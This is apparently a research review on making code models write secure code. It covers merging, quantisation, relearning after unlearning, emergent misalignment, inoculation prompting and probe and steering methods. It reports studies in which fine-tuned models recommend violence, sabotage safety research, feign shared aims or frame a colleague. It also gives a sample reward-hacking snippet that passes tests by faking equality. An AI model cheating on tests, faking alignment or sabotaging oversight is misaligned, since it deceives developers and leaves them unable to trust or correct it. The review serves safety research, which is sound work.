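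SafeHold reduced average compliance from 95% to 23%, compared with 72% for L_first alone and 43% for L_refusal alone. The result is sensitive to the weight on L_refusal. Average compliance rose to about 49% when the weight was halved and about 38% when it was doubled. The chosen weight was the best of the three for all five models, so compliance may be higher than 23% on a new model.

An older idea is to stop the model from learning the bad behaviour in the first place. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained a small set of removable parameters that make a model answer harmfully. They switched these on while fine-tuning the rest of the model, then switched them off afterwards. Because the model already gave the harmful answers during fine-tuning, its errors on those examples were small and led to only small changes in its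 own weights. Parameters trained on 100 harmful examples kept Llama-2-7B-Chat from learning the behaviour in 1,000 others. The approach could work for insecure code, given suitable examples, but Zhou and colleagues did not try it.

Both defences depend on whoever does the fine-tuning. Someone who downloads an open model can leave them out.

### Merging models

Developers sometimes combine two fine-tuned models by averaging their weights:

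θ_merged = λ · θ_A + (1 − λ) · θ_B

Suppose a base model with a security update from LoRA is merged with a copy of the same base model fine-tuned for another task. With λ at 0.5, the merged model has half of each update. Half of the security update may still be enough, but the other update may also push the same weights in the opposite direction. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) warns that such interference can weaken a model's safety training.

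Merging can also restore safety lost in fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) merges each fine-tuned model with the safer model it came from. Some of its models were fine-tuned to write code, but it tests whether their code works and whether they comply with harmful requests, not whether the code is secure. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only the layers that fine-tuning has made less safe. It reports a better balance of safety and usefulness than other defences on four chat models fine-tuned on harmless data.

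SafeMERGE was much less effective against harmful fine-tuning, a case its developers had left out. When Tian and colleagues applied it to their five models, the models still complied with an average of 83% of requests for malicious code.

### Quantisation

Many people run open models in quantised form, with each weight rounded to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Rounding can erase a small change made by fine-tuning. Suppose the 4-bit version stores values in steps of 0.01, and fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.031 to 0.034. Both values round to 0.03. With 8 bits the steps are 16 times finer, so the two values stay distinct.

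Rounding a model's weights matters most for unlearning methods that also protect the model's other abilities, because they tend to change the weights only slightly. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) tested several methods of making Llama-2-7B forget books and news articles. Rounding to 4 bits weakened the forgetting considerably in most cases, while rounding to 8 bits made less difference. The forgetting produced by gradient ascent survived the rounding, but such methods often work by damaging the whole model. The paper proposes unlearning with LoRA as a remedy. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also finds that rounding harms forgetting more than it harms general ability.

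*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that the effect depends on the test and the unlearning method, and that unlearning was much less stable for texts than for hazardous knowledge. Some newer methods are designed to hold up better. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score for reciting forgotten books stayed just under 1 at 4-bit precision, but the score for news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8.

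All of those results come from general text models. The evidence on code covers other questions:

- *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that 4-bit versions of Qwen models invented more software packages, and that more of the real packages they named had known vulnerabilities. The 8-bit versions were about as safe as the originals.
- *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) found that quantised code models often coped better with altered prompts than the originals did, but it measured whether the code worked, not whether it was secure.
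- *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) shows that someone can prepare a model to become insecure when a user compresses it. One such version of StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 76.8% of the time at full precision and 3.4% of the time at 4 bits. The paper's repair raised the 4-bit figure to 90.0%.

The StarCoder result shows that a security rate measured at full precision may not apply to the compressed model that people use. An attacker produced that result, so it doesn't show how compression affects a security update made in good faith.

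### Whether unlearned material comes back

Further training can also restore what a model seemed to have forgotten. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced Yi-6B, a general text model, from a score of 78.9 to zero on the material it was meant to forget. Retraining raised the score to 78.2, but 4-bit rounding and several kinds of prompting recovered nothing.

The text used for retraining affects what such a result means. In a small controlled experiment, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) made a model unlearn a secret and then retrained it on the secret itself. The secret returned after a single step, but anyone who can retrain a model this way already has the secret. When the researchers instead retrained the model on other text from the same domain, the probability of the secret was still below 0.3% after 50 steps.

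In a stricter test, researchers split the facts a model was trained to forget into two groups, retrain the model on one group and question it about the other. If it can again answer correctly about the second group, the information must still have been in the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading methods under this test, which suggests that many methods suppress knowledge without removing it.

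Studies disagree about whether training on harmless, unrelated text restores forgotten material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* cites work in which it did. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), unrelated text did not restore hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, but relevant text did, and training on one of the two subjects also restored the other. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that harmless text restores forgotten content mainly because its sentences have a similar structure. If the same is true of programs, code models could be especially vulnerable to this relearning, because so many files share the same structure.

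Some methods make forgotten material harder to recover. *RepSelect* (2026) made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn hazardous biology, and neither quantisation nor training on harmless biology texts raised the probability of the forgotten answers by more than 0.1 points. For code, the recovery test on PROD by Jiang and colleagues used prompts but not further training.

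## Studies of effects on behaviour that was not trained

Fine-tuning on code can change how a model answers questions unrelated to code. In the best-known case, researchers trained chat models to write insecure programs, and the models began to recommend murder and praise Nazis. Studies of fine-tuning for secure code usually look for side effects by measuring coding ability and sometimes over-refusal, which would not detect such a change.

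### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and call it emergent misalignment. They describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer was a program with a security hole and no comment or warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the program also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

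After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight everyday questions, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate GPT-4o judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman when a user complained about a husband.

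The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Most experiments on secure code use much smaller models than these, so the effect may be weaker there.

The rate also rose when the questions looked more like the training data, for example when the model had to write its answer as a Python string. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4o's rate rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

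### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues trained further models on different data to narrow down the cause:

| Training data | Similar broad misalignment? | Explanation this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Secure programs for the same tasks | No | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect |
| The same insecure programs, but the user asks for them, for example to teach a class | No | Insecure code is enough by itself |
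| Helpful answers to harmful requests | No | The model has just stopped refusing |

The models trained on insecure code also continued to refuse most openly harmful requests. Another experiment started from a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had no chat or safety training, and it became misaligned too. The effect therefore doesn't depend on safety training. (The exact rate for this model is unreliable, because some answers were both insecure code and misaligned, such as a script that displays "join my cult".)

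Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention behind the answers causes the effects on untrained behaviour. Giving code with a hidden security hole to someone who asked for working code goes against what they wanted, while giving vulnerable code to a teacher who asked for it does not.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that the teaching data can also cause misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and again found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But when they placed the questions within text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without that text. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

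A language model wrote the insecure programs in these experiments. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real projects. The model gave misaligned answers only when it had become incoherent, and the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% when the researchers limited incoherence. Ordinary human mistakes in training data may therefore cause less misalignment than code that a model wrote to be insecure.

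SafeCoder and the preference methods use insecure code in training to make a model less likely to write it, so these results give little reason to expect the same harm from those methods. SVEN's insecure prefix makes a model more likely to write such code, but its developers tested it on models that complete code and don't hold conversations.

### Whether secure code repairs wider behaviour

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what harmful fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal state into a few active "features" from a large set, here 2.1 million. They found the features that had become more active after the fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time. The most influential feature is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona"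 feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

They then took the GPT-4o model that they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on good examples. After 35 steps of four examples each, secure code had reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5%. (The paper gives the number of secure programs needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another.)

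After 180 steps of retraining, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level on a broader set of tests. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues think unrelated good examples may mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour, while examples from the same domain do more to reverse the original training.

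The experiment also provides little evidence about whether training on secure code would improve an ordinary model. The model tested had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and training on secure code reversed most of that misalignment. The original GPT-4o gives almost no misaligned answers on tests like this, so it has little room to improve.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such repairs may be slower than they appear. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair most of the damage, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and further training on risky advice made the model misaligned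 again. They tested one model and did not report results for code.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether training meant to remove misalignment might only hide it. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for a Python string, the rate was ten times higher, at 0.41%, but that is only about ten answers out of 2,400, so this result alone is weak evidence of a hidden problem.

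Mixing the good and bad data had a much larger hidden effect:

| Share of insecure code in training, with the rest ordinary chat | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in all these mixtures. This casts doubt on an earlier result from Wang and colleagues, who mixed secure and insecure programs, tested with ordinary questions only, and found even mild misalignment only when 75% of the programs were insecure. However, the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% were insecure.

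### Models that cheat on coding tests

A model can also learn bad behaviour from reinforcement learning on programming tasks. If the reward depends only on passing tests, the model may find a way to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Here is one way to cheat on a test of the database function:

```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

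def find_users(db, email):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

The test compares the result with the expected list of users and passes, because the returned object counts as equal to everything. Another trick is to end the program with a success code before the tests run.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of how learning to cheat on coding tasks affects models' other behaviour. They gave models descriptions of possible ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through extra training on invented documents. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training in which those methods worked. As the models learned to cheat, they also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' aims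 in unrelated tests.

Anthropic then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment to zero in tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. They suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its behaviour in particular contexts. Chat examples can correct the general tendencies and the behaviour in chats, but they give the model no practice at behaving well during agent tasks.

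OpenAI's earlier experiments found a narrower effect. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that cheated on about 80% of programming tasks by the end of its training, and a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 cheating solutions. Neither model gave any misaligned answers in the main test, but both were more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools they did not have, and to remove safety checks when doing so helped with a task.

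At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). All four learned to cheat when the prompt contained hints, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. The highest average misalignment score in that setting was 6.4%, for Olmo 32B. With invented documents in place of hints, one Olmo 7B model reached 12.8%.

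Most of that 12.8% came from one test, in which the model works for a trading firm that will give the model a larger role if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts. The same team also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on the original insecure programs, and its average score rose by only about 4 percentage points.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They encouraged the model to cheat by training it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a correct program fails. In five training runs, misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

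### Inoculation prompting

When a developer can't remove every bad example or make every test impossible to cheat, they can use inoculation prompting. They keep the flawed examples and tests but add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. Because the instruction already called for Spanish, the model learned only the capitals as a general behaviour.

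They suggest that this works because the instruction makes the training examples less surprising to the model. As an invented example, suppose the next token of a bad answer has a probability p of 10% without the instruction and 80% with it. The instruction then reduces the ordinary loss on that token from 2.30 to 0.22. The gradient that raises the token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it falls from 0.90 to 0.20. With a smaller gradient, the model has to change less in general.

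For the insecure programs, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This nearly eliminated misaligned answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that described code with subtle errors also worked, but a similar one with no mention of errors did not, so the instruction's meaning matters. In another experiment, an instruction worked only after the researchers had taught the model what it implied.

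However, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. Inoculation can stop a fault from spreading to other behaviour, but in these experiments it did not suppress the fault itself.

Anthropic applied inoculation to cheating by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives an example that includes the request "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", with the explanation that this will help the developers understand their training tasks better. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's experiments, and the company has begun to use it in training Claude.

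Attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results:

| Study | Model | Effect of inoculation on wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Reduced it to about the level of models that had not learned to cheat |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 7B | No clear benefit |

The second result is weak evidence against the method because Golechha and colleagues trained only one model per instruction. They also used a KL penalty, which, based on their later tests, may reduce misalignment and so leave less for inoculation to prevent.

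Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as acceptable. In interviews and debates, the model seemed to have accepted this view. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The model's answers about cheating were therefore a poor guide to how later training would affect it.

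The main objection to inoculation is that the model may learn to misbehave whenever it sees something like the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", made GPT-4.1 models give misaligned answers if they had been trained on insecure code with inoculation. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

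In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked its name in the format of those 90 examples. Most of the inoculated models, which were trained with an added instruction, rarely or never did so when given no instruction. When the training instruction was restored, the rate was close to 100%, and even an instruction with the opposite meaning could bring the behaviour back.

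*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial way to predict which prompts bring back misbehaviour. The prompts that brought back the most put the model in an internal state close to the one produced by the training instruction. Similarity between these internal states predicted the effect better than similarity between the texts.

The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers and often writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two conditions separately, using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. With the training instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to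 3.1%. These were still fine-tuning experiments, so they don't show how often the behaviour would return after reinforcement learning like Anthropic's.

### Why narrow training spreads

The persona account holds that a model learns from its original training data to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, and that fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens its imitation of villains because they would plausibly give such answers. The model then behaves like a villain in other ways too. The effects of OpenAI's toxic persona feature support this account, as do the self-descriptions of some reasoning models that were rewarded for bad answers, which said they had a "bad boy" persona. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models and links them to web texts about villains and domination.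 Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests instead that harmful fine-tuning makes the model worse at keeping different characters apart. It proposes a test that adds a loss during harmful fine-tuning to preserve how the model answers in other roles. If the model still became harmful in its usual assistant role, this collapse could not be the whole explanation.

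*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes the simpler explanation that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training. This may contribute to misalignment but can't fully explain it, because models without safety training also became misaligned, and models trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that harmful behaviour spreads beyond the training task through ordinary generalization from the training data. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's internal state for each of 822 test prompts and its average state for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model's answers to closer prompts tended to be more harmful, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This figure probably overstates the relationship for single prompts, because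 they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the model layer where it was strongest.

They also rewrote harmful advice as code and insecure code as advice. Models trained on data in code form were on average 52.5% less misaligned than models trained on the same content as advice. When they simply told a model to be evil, its answers showed no consistent link between distance and harm. They conclude that fine-tuning does not just switch the model to a general evil persona.

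Both accounts may be partly right. Distance helps predict which prompts will produce harmful answers, and it fits the finding that misalignment returns with coding prompts even when it doesn't appear with ordinary questions. But only the persona account explains why training on insecure code should lead a model to praise Nazis. A persona that appears only in some contexts would fit most of the evidence.

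Measurement may also explain some of the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge and the prompts, and models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways. In OpenAI's tests, for instance, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

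The differences matter for attempts to correct a model by changing its internal patterns. Li and colleagues took a version of Olmo 32B trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. When they removed the internal pattern associated with misalignment in that model, the rate fell to 1.30%. When they instead removed from the same model the pattern they had found in a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28%.

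## Measurements inside the models

Most of the experiments so far judged a model by its output. If a fine-tuned model writes a safe database query, the output can't show whether training removed the habit of building queries by joining strings or only made the model use it less. Several groups have therefore measured the numbers that open models with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters compute while reading or writing code.

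### Probes and steering vectors

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each. A linear probe is a small classifier that uses one layer's activations, a, to predict something about the code:

probability that the code is secure = σ(w · a + b)

where σ is the same function as in direct preference optimisation. Researchers run the model on code they have labelled secure or insecure, record the activations, and train only w and b. If the probe then does well on new code, the activations contain information about security.

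A steering vector changes the activations instead of reading them. The usual one is the difference between two averages:

v = (average of a over secure code) − (average of a over insecure code)

While the model writes, the software adds this vector at one layer l:

a_l ← a_l + αv

The later layers then work with the altered numbers. The strength α can also be negative, which pushes towards insecure code.

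Suppose each token has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for secure code and (1, 2) for insecure code. The difference between these averages, v, is (2, −1). A probe with weights w equal to v and bias b equal to −2.5 gives the activations (1.5, 2) an 18% probability of being secure. Adding v moves them to (3.5, 1) and raises the probability to 97%. The model may still not write safer code, because the later layers may not use this direction at all.

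### Security Concept Steering

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called Security Concept Steering in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*. They show a model a secure and an insecure version of a program, labelled (A) and (B), and ask it to choose one. They then append each answer in turn and record the activations at that answer. The steering vector is the average activation for the secure choice minus the average for the insecure one. They shuffle the labels so that the letters don't affect the result. About 50 pairs were enough.

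In Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of choice separated clearly at layer 15. Vectors from Python, C++ and Java pointed in similar directions.

Wendlinger and colleagues also compared the vector with the activations for each token of a program. In their example, a secure function for hashing passwords contains the three tokens that match the vector best, and a version using the outdated MD5 method contains the three that oppose it most. They conclude that models are often "aware" of a flaw as they write it, but one pair of functions can't show how often this happens. The name `md5` is itself a sign of insecure code, so the activations may reflect the word rather than the flaw.

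Larger tests support a weaker version of the claim. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on SVEN's Python pairs and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. Across five models, the probe rated the vulnerable function riskier than its repaired version in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked directly, the same models usually gave both versions the same written verdict. Comparing the models' probabilities for "yes" and "no" after step-by-step reasoning worked better than using the written verdicts, and the probe significantly beat that method on only one model.

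Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, found a stronger signal in C code. In up to 88% of pairs, the activations for the vulnerable version lay further along a single direction than those for its repair. But when a probe scored programs individually, it ranked a random vulnerable program above a random secure one only about 65% of the time. A small non-linear probe did no better. The activations show which of two versions is riskier much more reliably than whether a given program is vulnerable. Part of the signal may reflect differences unrelated to security between code before and after an edit, since the vulnerable version is always the earlier one.

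Steering tests whether the direction affects what the model writes. Wendlinger and colleagues used the 91 CodeGuard+ tasks. These are the joint rates:

| Model | No steering | Towards secure code | Towards insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.0% | 34.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2% | 48.7% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16B) | 52.8% | 60.3% | 47.3% |
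| CodeLlama-7B | 42.1% | 48.2% | 42.9% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 45.5% | 46.4% | 42.2% |

Steering towards secure code raised the joint rate of all six models, by between 0.9 and 7.5 percentage points. Steering away from it lowered the joint rate of four. In one example, Llama 3.1 wrote a database query with placeholders when steered towards secure code, and built the query by joining strings when steered away from it. Larger values of α raised the security rate further but broke more programs.

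Steering had a higher joint rate than SafeCoder on CodeLlama (48.2% against 25.5%), but a lower one on Mistral (42.2% against 49.0%). The paper also gives a figure of 48.7% for steered Mistral and does not explain the difference. SafeCoder may have been at a disadvantage because it trains models to follow instructions, while these tasks involve completing code.

Steering every token may disturb code that was already fine. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) added a steering correction only when a probe detected a risk. They report that this improved the security of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code by 8.9% and slightly raised its HumanEval scores.

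### Information that is present but not used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to choose the next token. OpenAI's work on the toxic persona feature provided causal evidence, because strengthening the feature changed the model's answers.

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, tested the difference on Llama 3.1 8B. They looked at attention heads, the components that let a token draw on earlier ones. The model has 1,024 of them. For each of five weaknesses, Yan and Yao took the 256 heads whose activations gave the best probes. They then switched each head off and measured

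effect = [log p(safe) − log p(unsafe)] with the head off − [log p(safe) − log p(unsafe)] with it on

where log p is the average per token for a given program. A negative effect means that the head normally favours the safe program.

A head's probe ranking was almost unrelated to its effect, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02. The most influential head for each weakness ranked between about 65th and 250th. However, testing only the best quarter of the heads makes a correlation harder to find. For path traversal, no head's probe reached even 65% accuracy.

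The steering results make the same point more convincingly. These are average changes over the five weaknesses, in percentage points, calculated from the published results:

| Method | Vulnerable programs | Working programs |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on 5,000 safe, working programs | −4.6 | −13.0 |
| Steering the heads with the best probes | −8.8 | +6.0 |
| Steering the heads with the largest effects | −20.8 | −6.1 |
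| The same, plus a second vector for working code | −26.1 | +7.5 |

Nearly all of the benefit from using a probe to choose attention heads came from one weakness, the unsafe loading of data. Fine-tuning made the model's code more vulnerable on two of the five weaknesses. CodeQL checked the programs for security, and GPT-4.1 judged whether they worked.

Yan and Yao chose the steering settings that performed best on the test tasks, so the table overstates how well steering works. When they chose the settings using separate examples, the version with two vectors still beat the unsteered model on four of the five weaknesses.

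### DeepGuard: training on several layers

Most security fine-tuning computes its loss from the model's final output. *DeepGuard* starts from the observation that probes often detect vulnerable code better at earlier layers:

| Model | Strongest layer | Probe confidence there | At the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder-8B | 9 of 32 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 9 of 36 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
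| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 7 of 24 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 22 of 32 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | the last | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The suggested reason is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, which leaves less room for a general distinction between safe and unsafe code. This is plausible but untested, and a probe can be confident without being accurate. Melo and colleagues also found that the signal weakened in the last layers, including in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

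*DeepGuard* uses LoRA and SVEN's 803 pairs. For each token, a small attention module combines the activations of the top four layers, and a second small network turns the result into a security score between 0 and 1. Averaging over a program gives s. The loss is

L = L_gen + 0.5 · max(0, m − (s_secure − s_insecure)) + L_KL

where L_gen is the ordinary loss on the secure program and L_KL is a KL penalty. The middle term is zero once the secure program scores higher than the insecure one by the margin m.

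The method also changes how the model picks tokens. During training, it builds a table that gives each token a value between −1 and 1, depending on whether the token appears more in secure or insecure programs. For example, `subprocess` has 0.75 and `format` has −1. The method then computes the prompt's score s and, at every step, adds (1 − s) times each token's value to the model's raw score for that token. If s is 0.4, the score for `format` drops by 0.6, which nearly halves its odds against a token with a value of zero.

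These are the joint rates on 18 tasks:

| Model | Base model | SVEN | CodeGuard+ | *DeepGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.6% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9% | 61.1% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.0% | 61.0% | 76.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.8% | 68.1% | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.8% | 74.2% | 63.8% | 80.7% |

The *DeepGuard* abstract reports an average improvement of 11.9% over "strong baselines such as SVEN". This is the relative improvement over SVEN alone, averaged over the five models, and the absolute improvement is 7.8 percentage points. CodeGuard+ did better than *DeepGuard* on both DeepSeek models.

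It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from changing the model's weights. With the token table switched off, Seed-Coder-8B's joint rate fell from 80.7% to 61.5%, slightly below the base model's, so the new weights alone did not improve it on this model. The multi-layer score still matters because it sets how strong the table's effect is, and using only the last layer reduced the joint rate to 73.8%. But Seed-Coder-8B did worse at ordinary programming with the table, solving 72.1% of HumanEval problems compared with 79.6% without it.

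### GoodVibe: training selected neurons

*GoodVibe* changes a much smaller part of the model. A neuron here is one output of a weight matrix, with its own row of weights. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model to label programs as secure or insecure, and compute the loss on its answers.
2. For each neuron, average the size of the loss gradient over all the programs. A large gradient means that a small change in the neuron would change the verdict a lot.
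3. Select the top 50 neurons in each weight matrix and group those with similar gradients.
4. Fine-tune only these neurons on secure code, with one shared update per group.

The grouping accounts for the small size. Without it, the method would train about 70 million parameters, far more than LoRA does here.

The test covered six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. These are average shares of programs judged safe:

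| Method | Parameters trained | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 32.8% | 57.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 9.0 billion | 84.7% | 85.5% |
| LoRA | 6.2 million | 86.1% | 75.2% |
| *GoodVibe* | 1.9 million | 87.6% | 77.6% |

(These averages are calculated from the results for each model. The paper's own averages differ by up to 2.5 points, and put *GoodVibe* and LoRA almost level on C++, at 87.5% and 87.4%.)

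*GoodVibe* comes out slightly ahead of LoRA, but its lead on C++ is due to CodeLlama, on which *GoodVibe* scored 86.6% and LoRA 52.6%. LoRA did better on four of the other five models. In the later comparison by Xu, Wu and colleagues, LoRA beat *GoodVibe* by about 10 points.

The judge was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. When GPT-5.2 was the judge instead, the improvement on Java shrank from about 20 points to 5, while C++ still improved by 29 points. General abilities, measured separately, fell by about 1% on average. The paper did not test whether the programs judged safe also worked.

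The paper argues that security reasoning is located in a small set of neurons. Its best evidence is a control experiment in which training randomly chosen neurons instead of the selected ones lowered the results by 24.0% on C++ and 14.9% on Java, so the selection helps. But training random neurons still produced more than half of the improvement on C++, which suggests that training many different parts of the model can make its code safer.

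The gradients also come from judging code, and the model may use different neurons to write it. Choosing a location by gradient doesn't guarantee small side effects either. In MUDAPIBench, AdaLoRA-L selected layers by gradient, and the edited models could barely program.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) used artificial tasks to study how fine-tuning affects a model's abilities. They found that it rarely changed the underlying abilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that made an ability seem to have changed or disappeared. When they trained the model further on a task that needed the hidden ability, the ability came back within a few steps.

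The measurements on code models fit this account. Models without special security training already had activations that distinguished vulnerable code from its repair, and adding one vector made their code safer. A method like SafeCoder could therefore work by changing how the model uses a distinction it already has, but measurements on models that haven't had this training can't establish that it does.

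Wendlinger and colleagues also steered models fine-tuned with SafeCoder. The joint rate rose from 25.5% to 28.3% on CodeLlama and from 49.0% to 50.0% on Mistral, so the security direction still had some effect after fine-tuning. Subtracting the vector would better test whether SafeCoder had removed the insecure pattern or only suppressed it. If insecure programs returned at their old rate, SafeCoder had only suppressed them. If they did not, the model might have lost the pattern, or it might now represent it in a direction the vector misses.
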